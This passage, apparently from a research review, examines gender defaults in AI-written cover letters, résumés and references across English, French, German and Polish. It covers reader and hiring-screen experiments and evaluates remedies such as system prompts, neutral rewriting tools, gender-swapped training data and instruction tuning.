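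The study used four pairs of lists, covering personality, the demands of the job, work and family, and explicitly gendered words such as "he" and "woman":

| Word lists | Correlation between advertisement and application | Average shift | Strength of the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.64 | More masculine | Weaker |
| Demands of the job | 0.71 | Less masculine | Weaker |
| Work and family | 0.45 | More masculine | Stronger |
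| Explicitly gendered words | 0.78 | More masculine | Stronger |

The correlations show that the applications largely adopted the style of the advertisements. Some of this is just good letter writing. If an employer asks for a "confident" person who works well under pressure, a sensible applicant will respond to that.

The paper concludes that ChatGPT amplifies gender bias, but its results are mixed, since two of the four leanings became weaker. For personality, the average moved towards the masculine while the leaning weakened, which can happen when the applications tone down feminine wording from the advertisements. On all four lists, the scores varied less in the applications than in the advertisements, so the model made the texts more alike. With 33,000 pairs, even a very small shift can be statistically significant.

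The masculine shift in explicitly gendered words is the result most relevant to assumed gender, but the ranking comes from a model of the same type as BERT, which had a masculine default in the experiments by de Vassimon Manela and colleagues. A preference for "he" would cancel out if it were equally strong in the advertisement and the application. It may not be, because the advertisement addresses strangers and the application is a letter in the first person. Counting the gender markers in the applications would be a more direct test.

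### Traces that survive anonymisation

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in German to see whether a résumé still reveals the applicant's gender after an employer removes the name. They took 30 real profiles without personal details from a job-matching service and combined each with 40 names. Half the names were German and half Turkish, and half of each group were women's. Every applicant was 40 years old. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés, each with a short extract from a cover letter, and was told to fill in missing details instead of leaving placeholders.

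The researchers found no consistent difference between men and women in résumé length or in the number of agentic or communal words.

They then removed names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles. "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", the ordinary masculine form, and both "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) became a single combined form. Finally, they trained a simple program to guess from the remaining words whether the original name was a man's or a woman's. The program weights each word by

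(times it appears in the résumé) × [ln(total résumés / résumés containing it) + 1]

Rarer words count for more. A word that appears once in a résumé gets a weight of 1 if all 1,200 résumés contain it, and about 4 if only 60 do. The researchers always tested the program on profiles that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't rely on having memorized that a certain career belonged to a woman.

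| Model | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish name guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

(Random guessing would be right half the time.)

A few words explain most of the program's success. "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, indicated a woman in every model. The combined form of "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) indicated a man with GPT-4o mini, as did "Profi" (a professional) with Gemini. Qwen's clues for men included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented), and the latter does fit the agentic stereotype.

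The models apparently called men "Fachmann" but used the neutral "Fachkraft" for women instead of "Fachfrau". Guides to inclusive German recommend such neutral wording, and it reveals gender here only because the models used it more for women than for men. One possible reason is that "Fachkraft", though it applies to both sexes, is grammatically feminine. Leininger and colleagues didn't test this.

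An ordinary reader probably wouldn't notice the clue, and a program that had never learned the pattern wouldn't use it. The experiment shows that the texts contain the information, but it doesn't show that any employer acts on it. Merging "Fachkraft" with the other two words might remove much of this information, at least for GPT-4o mini, where the guessing program needed only about five words on average.

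The weak results for Turkish names contrast with the invented foreign schools in the American résumés. Newer models could be one reason. Another could be that the German profiles already listed education, experience and languages, while Armstrong and colleagues supplied only a name, which left GPT-3.5 far more to invent. Some clues to origin did appear, such as Turkish as a mother tongue, but they were too rare to help the program much.

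### Which findings are defaults, and do they hold for newer models?

The table separates assumptions about an unknown applicant from reactions to a name or stated gender:

| Finding | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A bachelor's degree and a recent graduation (Armstrong and colleagues) | Default | GPT-3.5 |
| Men older than women when the model chooses the gender (Guilbeault and colleagues) | Default | GPT-4o mini |
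| Applications that take over the style of the advertisement (*Probing social bias in labor market text generation by ChatGPT*) | Default | GPT-3.5 |
| Fewer surnames from disadvantaged castes and tribes (*Can AI Judge You?*) | Default | Models of 2026 |
| Less experience for women's names (Armstrong and colleagues, Guilbeault and colleagues) | Reaction | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini |
| Foreign schools and jobs for Asian and Hispanic names (Armstrong and colleagues) | Reaction | GPT-3.5 |
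| More communal wording for women (Wan and colleagues, Kaplan, Kong and colleagues) | Reaction | Several models of 2022 to 2024 |
| Equally strong cover letters for men and women (Morehouse and colleagues) | Reaction (none found) | GPT-4 |
| "Fachkraft" for women (Leininger and colleagues) | Reaction | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3 |

Two of these studies used the same names with different models, and the experience gap is the only numerical difference that both found. Both models came from OpenAI and date from 2024 or earlier.

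Only the findings on Indian surnames and German vocabulary come from models released in 2025 or 2026. The German study is the only one here that looked for agentic and communal differences in models that recent, and it found no broad ones. Newer models may write more evenly about men and women, but the result could equally be due to the detailed profiles, the German language or the résumé format, which has less room for praise than a reference. Giving a current model the biographies from Wan and colleagues would help separate these explanations.

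For age, a useful repeat would leave the date of birth out of the request and ask for an ordinary résumé without a name. The researchers could then record how many résumés include a graduation year and the age that year implies.

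## Who is harmed by a wrong default, and how much?

A default is wrong when it doesn't match the person using the text, which happens to some people more often than others. Of the French letters that Ducel and colleagues collected, 42% were masculine and 20% feminine, so a woman would get a letter in the wrong gender about twice as often as a man. Men might have more to correct in English sample résumés, since newer models may favour women there.

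The harm depends on whether the applicant notices, how the employer reads the text, and whether software screens it first.

### Applicants who correct the draft

For an applicant who spots the error, the main harm is the time it takes to fix it. A man who got BLOOM's hairdressing letter would have to change its four feminine markers, which might take a minute. At the rates found for French, a woman who generated 50 letters would have to correct about 21 of them, and a man about 10. Ducel and colleagues didn't give the letters to applicants, so they didn't measure how long corrections take or how much applicants mind.

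Applicants can also easily miss a word with the wrong gender. "Motivé" and "motivée" sound the same, so reading the letter aloud doesn't help, and an applicant who corrects three words out of four sends a letter that mixes masculine and feminine forms.

### Applicants who overlook it

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's bias ends up in text that people write themselves. The researchers asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns.

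Some students wrote without AI, and some had help from the model Llama 3.3 with neutral instructions. The rest used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three prompts, but they wrote the final text themselves. A program then classified each sentence as agentic or communal:

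| Help with writing | Students | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Gap in points | Essays suggesting a stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 75.0% | 63.2% | 12 | 45.0% |
| Neutral model | 41 | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3 | 39.0% |
| Biased model | 42 | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24 | 71.4% |

The gap was twice as large with the biased model as with no AI. Nearly all the change came from the essays about women, which became much less agentic.

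The researchers also had the model write essays on its own, and the gap was 2 points with the neutral instructions and 34 with the biased ones. That is an increase of 32 points, compared with 21 in the students' essays, so roughly two thirds of the bias passed into the students' writing. There were only about 20 students for each combination of assistant and gender, so the real proportion could be quite different.

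None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. They also didn't feel more influenced than the students who used the neutral model.

Texts written with the neutral model described men and women in a similar style, but the suggested jobs leaned male. Students proposed a typically male job for 62% of the men and 60% of the women, and the model on its own did so for 67.5% of each. Hossain and colleagues see this as a male default in the model. The four biographies that everyone worked from may also have happened to suit such jobs.

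The biographies in this experiment stated each person's gender, so it didn't test assumed gender. The researchers also created the bias on purpose, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have a weaker effect. A wrong "he" is much easier to spot than a shortage of agentic sentences, so the result is more worrying for differences in tone, such as those Wan and colleagues found in reference letters, than for pronouns.

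### Can a model's suggestions reduce bias?

The same kind of influence can work in a woman's favour. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people in the United States compared two recent graduates, Jennifer and John, whose résumés listed matching qualifications for a financial analyst job. Participants wrote a short evaluation of each candidate while GPT-4o suggested phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically feminine ("social, friendly and approachable") or stereotypically masculine ("confident in financial analysis"), depending on the participant's group.

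| Suggestions for Jennifer | Average salary for Jennifer | Average salary for John | Difference | Chose to hire Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 41.5% |
| Feminine | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 39.7% |
| Masculine | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 44.6% |

Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant salary gap with neutral and feminine suggestions but not with masculine ones, and they conclude that the masculine suggestions eliminated the gap. This doesn't show that the masculine suggestions even reduced it. The gap was $628 smaller with masculine suggestions than with neutral ones, but the published t statistics imply a margin of error of about $880, so the reduction could be chance. The gap was also smaller with feminine suggestions than with neutral ones, the opposite of what one would expect if feminine wording lowered women's pay. The differences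 in hiring choices could easily be chance too.

The suggestions did change the wording, and they seem to have done some harm. Participants accepted about three quarters of them and seldom edited those, so around 40% of the words in the evaluations came from the model. With masculine suggestions, 126 people said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, compared with 149 in a neutral group of about the same size. This may be because people sometimes penalise women for seeming assertive.

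### What do readers picture?

If the error stays in the letter, its effect depends on the reader. The closest evidence comes from experiments on masculine generics, all of which used text written by people.

In *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009) describe the best-known experiment, which they had published in 2008. Participants read a sentence about a group of people, such as social workers walking through a station. They then decided whether a second sentence, which mentioned some of the men or some of the women, was a sensible continuation. Of the 36 groups, 12 were ones people associate with men, 12 with women and 12 with neither. The French and German nouns were masculine generics.

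Jarrett (2008) reports in *Can grammar be sexist?* that English readers followed gender stereotypes, and for neutral groups they accepted men and women equally often. French and German readers accepted men more often for every kind of group, even beauticians, and took longer to accept the sentences about women. Jarrett gives the number of participants only as "dozens".

Language itself seems to be responsible, not just differences between countries. Sato, Gygax and Gabriel (2013), in *Gender inferences*, gave a similar task to people who spoke both French and English, who interpreted the groups as male in French but followed stereotypes in English.

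Brauer and Landry (2008) found the same tendency in five French studies. In these, for example, adults named possible prime ministers or their favourite singers, and schoolchildren drew a person at work. The masculine form brought fewer women to mind each time. The effect can be large. *Experimental investigations around gender-fair language* (Storme, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, 30% of the answers were female for "personne" (a feminine noun for a person of any gender), compared with 16.9% for the masculine "individu".

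People who know that "he" can include both sexes may still picture a male. In a 1984 study by Hyde, cited by Gygax and colleagues, American students wrote a story about a child whom the instructions called "he", as in "When a kid goes to school, he often feels excited". Only 21% of the college students' stories were about a girl, although 84% of these students could explain that use of "he".

Most of these experiments tested nouns, whereas a cover letter reveals gender mainly through endings such as the one in "motivé". Storme and colleagues tested endings in two experiments with 108 French speakers each, one with written sentences and one with spoken ones. They used nouns like "individu" and "personne", which have a fixed grammatical gender but can refer to anyone. Participants rated the person in each sentence from 1 (a man) to 7 (a woman).

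Masculine nouns led to more male ratings than feminine ones, and an ending that agreed with the noun, as in "arrivé" or "arrivée" (arrived), widened the difference. In the statistical model, silent endings increased the effect of the noun's gender from 0.88 to about 1.30 in writing, and audible endings increased it to about 1.15. A single ending therefore seems to have a noticeable effect, although these numbers are not points on the rating scale. The experiments tested only one added ending, while a French letter can easily contain four.

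The evidence is mixed. Keith, Hartwig and Richter (2022), in *Ladies First or Ladies Last*, point out that earlier studies often had small and selective samples. In one of two French experiments by the linguist Clara Stumm, readers took masculine nouns to refer to both men and women.

These results are also hard to apply to a signed letter. The participants had no other information about the person's gender, but an employer who reads "je suis motivé" above the name Marie Dupont also sees a woman's first name. The employer is more likely to think that Marie made a spelling mistake, or didn't read what a chatbot wrote for her, than to picture a man. The research on masculine generics applies better to an anonymous application, or to one signed with a name that doesn't reveal gender.

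### Do masculine advertisements discourage women?

A default can also affect people before they apply, if an employer uses a model to write the job advertisement. Studies of this again used human-written text.

In a 2005 study by Chatard and colleagues, French-speaking 14- and 15-year-olds read job descriptions written either in the masculine only or with both gendered forms, such as "mécanicien/mécanicienne", and rated their ability to complete the training for each job. Storme cites the study as evidence that the masculine form lowers girls' confidence. Gygax and colleagues report that the masculine form lowered the confidence of both girls and boys, which makes the result harder to explain by girls feeling excluded. Perhaps the descriptions with both forms seemed more welcoming.

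Storme also cites a 2024 study by Hetjens and Hartmann in which women were less interested in advertisements written in the masculine. Liu and colleagues mention research on style rather than grammar, in which replacing phrases like "entrepreneurial spirit" with more neutral wording made women more likely to apply.

In a newer experiment, Storme and Storme showed 180 French speakers advertisements for 12 roles and asked them to estimate the share of women among the people each advertisement was aimed at. Estimates were higher when the advertisement named both genders or avoided gender than when it used the masculine form. Naming both genders also made readers rely less on stereotypes about the role. The experiment didn't measure applications, so it doesn't show whether the masculine form discourages women from applying.

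### Does a model that writes "he" prefer men?

Drafting a letter and comparing named candidates are separate tasks, so a model that defaults to "he" in every draft won't necessarily favour men when it screens applications.

In screening tests, models often favour women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked each model to choose the better candidate. Rozado ran each comparison twice, swapping the names the second time, so differences between the CVs cancelled out.

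The models chose the female-named candidate in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions. Every model chose women more often than men, and women also led in all 70 professions, though the lead for carpenters was small enough to be chance. The preference was stronger in professions with more women, so stereotypes still had some influence. When the CV also stated the candidate's gender, women's share rose to 58.9%.

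The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 clearly favored it. If the two effects are independent, a woman would be chosen about 70% of the time when her CV came first and 43% when it came second. A man could therefore gain more from being listed first than he would lose because of his gender.

When the models rated one CV at a time, the advantage for women almost disappeared. It was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a clear difference. Rozado used model-written CVs of closely matched quality, so gender and order may have decided comparisons that were otherwise close. If one candidate were clearly stronger, both effects could be much smaller.

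In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for women even when models didn't compare candidates directly. They converted 60 real résumés to a standard Japanese format and had five models score each one with 12 female and 12 male names. Female-named candidates scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o showed the strongest bias toward female names, and Llama 3.3 showed no clear bias.

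Whether women or men do better seems to depend on what the model has to decide. In the experiments by Keita and colleagues, for example, models gave men slightly higher salary estimates for the same work history.

None of these tests included an application with conflicting gender cues, such as a woman's CV with "he" in the attached reference. In the Japanese experiment, the name accounted for almost all of the gender effect, so a correct name at the top might outweigh a wrong pronoun further down. That is only a guess, and a screening model could also treat the mismatch as a mistake or as a sign that the documents belong to different people.

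### People whom both "he" and "she" misdescribe

Any text that assumes "he" or "she" misgenders a non-binary applicant who uses neither. Based on the French shares from Ducel and colleagues, at least 62% of the letters would do this. A default that favoured men and women equally would not help this applicant.

Corrections also take more work. In English, changing "he has" to "they have" means changing the verb too. In French, the applicant has to either rewrite the sentence to avoid a gendered ending or use a form such as "motivé·e". That spelling may lead an employer to guess that the applicant is non-binary, which the applicant might have preferred to keep private.

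Doyen and Todirascu explain that the French masculine generic is supposed to cover non-binary people too. The experiments on readers make it doubtful that it does in practice. For German, *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German* covers 38 studies and concludes that gender-fair wording helps readers think of non-binary people as well as women.

The hiring experiments provide little information about non-binary applicants. Liu and colleagues compared only a man and a woman, and Rozado lists using only two genders as a limitation. In one of Rozado's tests, adding "he/him" or "she/her" after a name slightly raised a candidate's chances, to 53%. The test didn't include "they/them", so it can't show whether a non-binary applicant would get the same benefit.

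### Has a default cost anyone an interview?

None of these studies links a default in a generated letter to a lost interview or a lost job. The reader experiments measured what people pictured, and the screening experiments used names the researchers had chosen. Liu and colleagues asked about hiring, but the decisions were hypothetical.

Claims about effects on hiring can rest on weaker evidence than they seem to. Kim et al. (2022), who studied how French speakers match first names to roles, write that the male bias of masculine forms has led to hiring practices that favour men. As support, they cite Rudinger et al. (2018) and Zhao et al. (2018), which appear to be the papers that introduced Winogender and WinoBias, two pronoun tests that don't involve employers.

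Researchers could measure the effect by sending employers matched applications, some with a wrong gender marker, and counting the interview invitations. They would also need a third version with an ordinary spelling mistake. Without it, if an applicant named Marie got fewer invitations with "motivé" than with "motivée", they couldn't tell whether employers had reacted to the wrong gender or just to a spelling mistake.

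## What corrects a default?

A user can correct a default in one letter by adding a few words to the request. A product maker can add similar instructions for every user, and the model's developer can change its training. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on related tasks, such as answering questions in German or rewriting Polish texts, so their effect on a real cover letter could be larger or smaller than in those tests.

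### What a user can ask for

The quickest remedy is to state the applicant's gender. The user still has to check the result, because some of the French letters that Ducel and colleagues collected came out masculine even after the feminine "je suis diplômée". Stating the gender can also change how the model describes the applicant. For example, it may describe a woman in more communal language.

A user who would rather not give a gender can ask for a template with a placeholder for the name and no gendered words. How much has to change depends on the language, as this short reference for a warehouse supervisor shows:

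| Language | Masculine template | Neutral template |
|---|---|---|
| English | [Name] is a motivated supervisor. He was promoted in 2023, and he is ready to lead a larger team. | [Name] is a motivated supervisor. They were promoted in 2023, and they are ready to lead a larger team. |
| French | [Nom] est un responsable motivé. Il a été promu en 2023, et il est prêt à diriger une plus grande équipe. | [Nom] occupe un poste de responsable et fait preuve de motivation. Après une promotion en 2023, [Nom] est en mesure de diriger une plus grande équipe. |

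In English, "he" becomes "they" twice, and the verbs change to match. The French template has six masculine markers: "un", "motivé", "promu", "prêt" and "il" twice. The recent neutral pronoun "iel" can replace "il", but the other four markers each need a new construction. "Motivé" becomes the noun "motivation", "promu" becomes "promotion", and "est prêt à" (is ready to) becomes "est en mesure de" (is in a position to).

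The contrast is even greater in the first person. "I am a motivated supervisor" is already gender-neutral, while a writer would still have to remove "un" and "motivé" from "je suis un responsable motivé" because both are masculine.

A French template can also offer both forms in brackets, as in "[motivé/motivée]". The applicant has to delete one form, but a leftover bracket is much easier to notice than a missing "e". Writing "diplômé·e" in the prompt is a poor substitute because it left the gender gap in the French letters almost unchanged.

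The user's wording also matters. Doyen and Todirascu counted neutral nouns such as "personne" as a share of all nouns for people in their six models' answers. The share was 15 to 18% when the question contained no masculine generic, and 5 to 9% when it did. The two sets of questions covered different topics, which may explain some of the drop. Still, it is easy to ask for a letter for "une personne qui postule" (a person who is applying) instead of "un candidat".

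A chatbot could also ask before it writes. For a French letter, it only needs to ask whether the user wants masculine, feminine or neutral forms, and for an English cover letter it doesn't need to ask anything. None of the studies discussed here tested this. Asking would probably prevent most wrong guesses, though it adds a step for the user. A model can still switch forms halfway through a letter, as some did after "diplômée".

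### Instructions from the product maker

Few users will think to add such requests. A product maker can add them in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

In *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, Schmidt and Hess (2026) tested a system prompt for gender-neutral German. The prompt instructed the model to avoid the generic masculine, to prefer forms such as "Mitarbeitende" (employees), and to use equal numbers of women's and men's names. They wrote 50 requests on topics such as work and everyday situations, each in masculine, feminine and neutral versions. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered all 150 requests with and without the system prompt, and a larger model labelled the answers.

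| Answers that | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Used neutral or inclusive wording | 12% | 42% |
| Matched the gender in the request | 47% | 24% |

The rise from 12% to 42% is too large to be chance, but more than half of the answers were still gendered.

Schmidt and Hess expected the fall in the second row, and some of it results from how they measured it. Only a third of the requests were neutral, so a model that answered every request neutrally would match 33% of them. The actual figure was lower, perhaps because mixed forms such as "Lehrer\*innen" (teachers of any gender) don't match any of the three versions.

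The loss matters to some applicants. A woman who calls herself a "Lehrerin" (female teacher) may not want a letter about a "Lehrkraft" (teacher of either sex), even though the word isn't wrong. A product maker could limit the instruction to cases where the user hasn't stated a gender, but the published example doesn't test that version.

The result comes from one small model. When Schmidt and Hess repeated the labelling, 99% of the labels stayed the same, so the labelling model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes twice. The researchers also checked the labels by hand but gave no accuracy figure.

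*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* includes a more detailed instruction for German, which recommends neutral endings such as "-kraft" and "-personal" and discourages invented words that sound unnatural. It allows the gender asterisk only when there is no neutral alternative and the user has already used the asterisk. In every language, a judging model flagged fewer gender assumptions in text generated with instructions of this kind, though the size of the decrease varied.

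A German ending such as "-kraft" hides gender only if the model uses it for everyone. In the résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied, "Fachkraft" revealed that a candidate was a woman because the models used other words for men.

Models haven't always been able to write correct gender-neutral German. *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT used neutral forms only when the prompt did, and sometimes produced non-words such as "Experte:r" for "expert".

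General appeals to fairness look less promising than concrete rules about wording. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested how seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, judged 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. Adding a sentence about evaluating all candidates fairly did not consistently reduce the differences between men and women, and neither did asking the models to give reasons. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate of any gender.

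However, their measure could have missed partial improvements. It averages 1 − p over the comparisons between genders, where p is the p-value of a statistical test. With about 3,000 answers per gender to each question, even a fairly small difference can give a p-value near 0 and a score near 1. An instruction could therefore halve a gap without changing the score much. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about defaults, because it tested how models treat a known gender.

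### Giving a model its own explanation

Dimgba and colleagues tried to balance whole batches of characters by using the model's own explanation of an earlier imbalance. They worked with 25 occupational groups and asked for 24 stories about each. The method has four steps:

1. Ask for 24 stories in which every character has a gender and an ethnicity.
2. Count the characters in each category.
3. Show the model the totals, and ask why they came out that way and which words in the prompt influenced them.
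4. Ask for 24 new stories in balanced proportions, and include the explanation in the prompt.

For comparison, the researchers also simply asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of genders and ethnicities. The table gives the number of occupational groups, out of 25, with exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
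| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

There was little gender imbalance to correct. Women made up 51.5% of the characters in each model's stories after the plain request. A 12–12 split was also already more common than chance would produce, since tossing a coin for each character would give one in only about four of the 25 groups. Dimgba and colleagues acknowledge that their method had "limited room" to improve gender representation.

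The explanation worked better than the plain request for balance only with Claude. With GPT-4 Turbo, it made the imbalance worse. Women outnumbered men in 17 groups, up from 11 after the plain request, and men outnumbered women in none. Each number seems to come from a single batch per group, so a difference of three or four groups could easily be due to chance.

Even Claude's improvement may not be due to the explanation. The final request also asked for balanced genders within each ethnic group, which the simpler one didn't. That instruction alone could have produced the result.

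The imbalances were larger for ethnicity, but the method's improvement could still be modest. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of characters who would have to change ethnic group to make the groups equal in size fell from 23.5% to 20.3%.

A product maker can balance a batch more directly by using an ordinary program to list 12 women and 12 men and put each character's gender in the prompt. The model then has no gender to assume, so the batch stays balanced unless the model misgenders a character. Neither approach helps with a single reference letter, which has no proportions to balance.

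### Rewriting a finished text

A second program can find and replace gendered words in an existing text. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) presents such a system for French, which replaces masculine plurals such as "lecteurs" (readers) with collective nouns such as "lectorat" (readership). A collective noun keeps the same grammatical gender whoever belongs to the group.

Take the sentence "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper). GeNRe rewrites it in four steps:

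1. It finds a noun from its dictionary of 315 pairs, in this case "lecteurs".
2. It looks for the words that have to agree with the noun: "les", "assidus" and "financent".
3. It replaces "lecteurs" with "lectorat".
4. It changes the other words to match, which gives "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal".

To measure GeNRe's accuracy, the researchers manually rewrote 500 sentences from Wikipedia and the European Parliament. Compared with these versions, the original sentences had a word error rate of about 12.5%, and GeNRe's output had a rate of about 4%.

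The individual steps are less reliable than that figure suggests, because most words in a sentence don't need to change. In step 2, the system found 83% of the words that had to agree, but 23% of the words it selected were wrong. In step 4, it produced the correct form only 75% of the time. Agreement errors were the most common, with 169 in the 500 sentences. In one case GeNRe introduced the singular noun "actorat" (a group of actors) but left the verb in the plural.

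General-purpose models need help with this task. Claude 3 Opus had an error rate of 12.3% when the researchers simply asked it to use collective nouns, hardly better than leaving the text alone. In one sentence, it changed a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to "le négoce" (trade). When the prompt included the right nouns from the dictionary, the error rate fell to 4.5%. Asking Claude to correct GeNRe's output raised the error rate to 10.1%. Some of these errors may be harmless rephrasing, since the measure counts every departure from the version written by hand.

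GeNRe would correct little in a cover letter, because a collective noun cannot replace a single applicant. In BLOOM's hairdressing letter, a system of this kind could change "mes clients" to "ma clientèle", but "coiffeuse" and "motivée" would remain. Doyen and Todirascu also cite research in which neutral wording was less effective than other inclusive forms at countering readers' tendency to picture men, though French speakers find it less controversial.

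### Swapping genders in the training text

Developers can try to remove the default from the model itself. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave counterfactual data augmentation its name. Their version works as follows:

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "waiter" and "waitress".
2. Copy every training text, and replace each listed word in the copy with its partner.
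3. Leave a word unchanged if it refers to someone with a proper name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".
4. Use grammatical labels to decide whether "her" should become "his" or "him".
5. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

For example:

- Original: "She worked as a waitress, and her supervisor often praised her."
- Copy: "He worked as a waiter, and his supervisor often praised him."

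The first "her" shows possession and becomes "his", while the second is an object and becomes "him".

Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences to a corpus balances male and female pronouns but doesn't increase the share of neutral ones. Suppose "his" appears in 60% of the relevant sentences, "her" in 25% and "their" in 15%. After the copies are added, "his" and "her" each appear in 42.5%, and "their" still appears in 15%. A model that matched these frequencies would favor neither gender but would still assume one in 85% of cases.

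Lu and colleagues tested the method on two programs that work out who a pronoun refers to. The difference between male and female pronouns fell by about two thirds, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. In a small language model, bias fell by 46%, or by 85% when the researchers left out the grammatical exceptions.

The language model test compared how likely each occupation was after "He is a" and "She is a". This measures occupational stereotypes and, by design, excludes how common each pronoun is, so it can't detect an overall default.

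The word list was also imperfect. It pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "governor" with "matron", so a reference for a manager would get a copy about a manageress, a word few English speakers still use.

### Names and agreement

If names in the training text are left unchanged, the model can still learn to connect James with mechanics and Emily with nursing, but swapping them causes other problems. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, matched 29 common men's names with 29 women's names. In one of their examples, a news sentence about the treasury secretary Timothy Geithner becomes one about "Cynthia Geithner", and "guy" becomes "feminine", producing the phrase "give this feminine some tips". Many such copies could teach a model bad English and false facts about real people.

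Swapping is harder in languages where several words have to agree:

| Language | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| English | The candidate is motivated, and he has led his team. | The candidate is motivated, and she has led her team. |
| French | Le candidat est motivé, et il a dirigé son équipe. | La candidate est motivée, et elle a dirigé son équipe. |

The English copy needs two changes and the French copy needs four. The French program must also leave some words unchanged. "Dirigé" stays the same because it follows "avoir", and "son" depends on the word "équipe", not on the team's leader. If the program misses one ending, it produces "la candidate est motivé", and the model trains on the mistake that the method should prevent. GeNRe's difficulties with agreement suggest that simple tools would make such errors fairly often.

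Results in English can be very good on narrow tests. Hossain, Haque and colleagues continued the training of BERT on several thousand news sentences and their swapped copies. They tested it on 51 sentence patterns and 60 occupations, using this measure:

average over occupations of | average over sentences of log₂ [P(he) / P(she)] |

A value of 0 means that the two pronouns are equally likely, and 1 means that one is typically twice as likely as the other. The measure ignores which gender is likelier, so it detects both defaults and stereotypes. BERT's value fell from 1.27 to 0.08, which means the likelier pronoun went from about 2.4 times as likely as the other to about 1.06 times. For "his" and "her", the ratio fell from about 5.7 to 1.3. BERT's accuracy at recognising positive and negative film reviews stayed at about 92%.

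The researchers chose training sentences that mentioned the same 60 occupations as the test, so the test doesn't show whether the correction carries over to other occupations. BERT also fills gaps in sentences rather than writing letters. In the retraining experiments on OLMo 2, which is closer to a modern chatbot, swapping pronouns reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Simple pronoun swapping can work as well as newer methods. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compares them on a classification task. The gap in accuracy between the genders was 7.2 points without correction, 1.9 with the paper's method and 0.7 with pronoun swapping. Swapping slightly lowered overall accuracy, to 95.6%.

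### More text or better examples?

Another option is to collect more text from the groups and fields that the corpus lacks, such as application letters or writing by people in manual trades. This text could show what female mechanics write in their own applications, which a gender-swapped article about a male mechanic can't. But new text is also skewed. Real letters from mechanics would come mostly from men, so a developer might still have to swap or select them.

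No study discussed here tests this remedy directly, but a Polish experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) compared multilingual models with models trained further on large amounts of Polish. They asked each to rewrite conventional Polish, in which the masculine covers everyone, in gender-inclusive form, such as changing "szli" (they walked, masculine) to "szli i szły", which adds the feminine. The Polish models did no better than the multilingual ones, and both scored close to zero. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute this to the extra Polish text, which also mostly used the masculine generic.

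They then trained the models on 23,532 example rewrites based on texts that people had revised by hand. This is a form of post-training. The score combines the share of a model's changes that were correct with the share of the necessary changes that it made, and 100 is perfect. The best model, Bielik-11B, had these results:

| Version of Bielik-11B | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 |
| With a few examples in the prompt | 1.9 |
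| With a detailed system prompt in English | 3.1 |
| After training on the example rewrites | 68.7 |
| After training, with a system prompt in Polish | 41.2 |

Training worked far better than instructions here, and the trained model performed worse when a system prompt was added. The best version still missed about a third of the necessary changes, and about a quarter of the changes it made were wrong. The extra Polish text seemed to help once the model had good examples, since the best multilingual model scored only 60.2.

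The cost to general ability was small. Bielik's accuracy on a large set of Polish exam questions fell from 56.6% to 55.7%.

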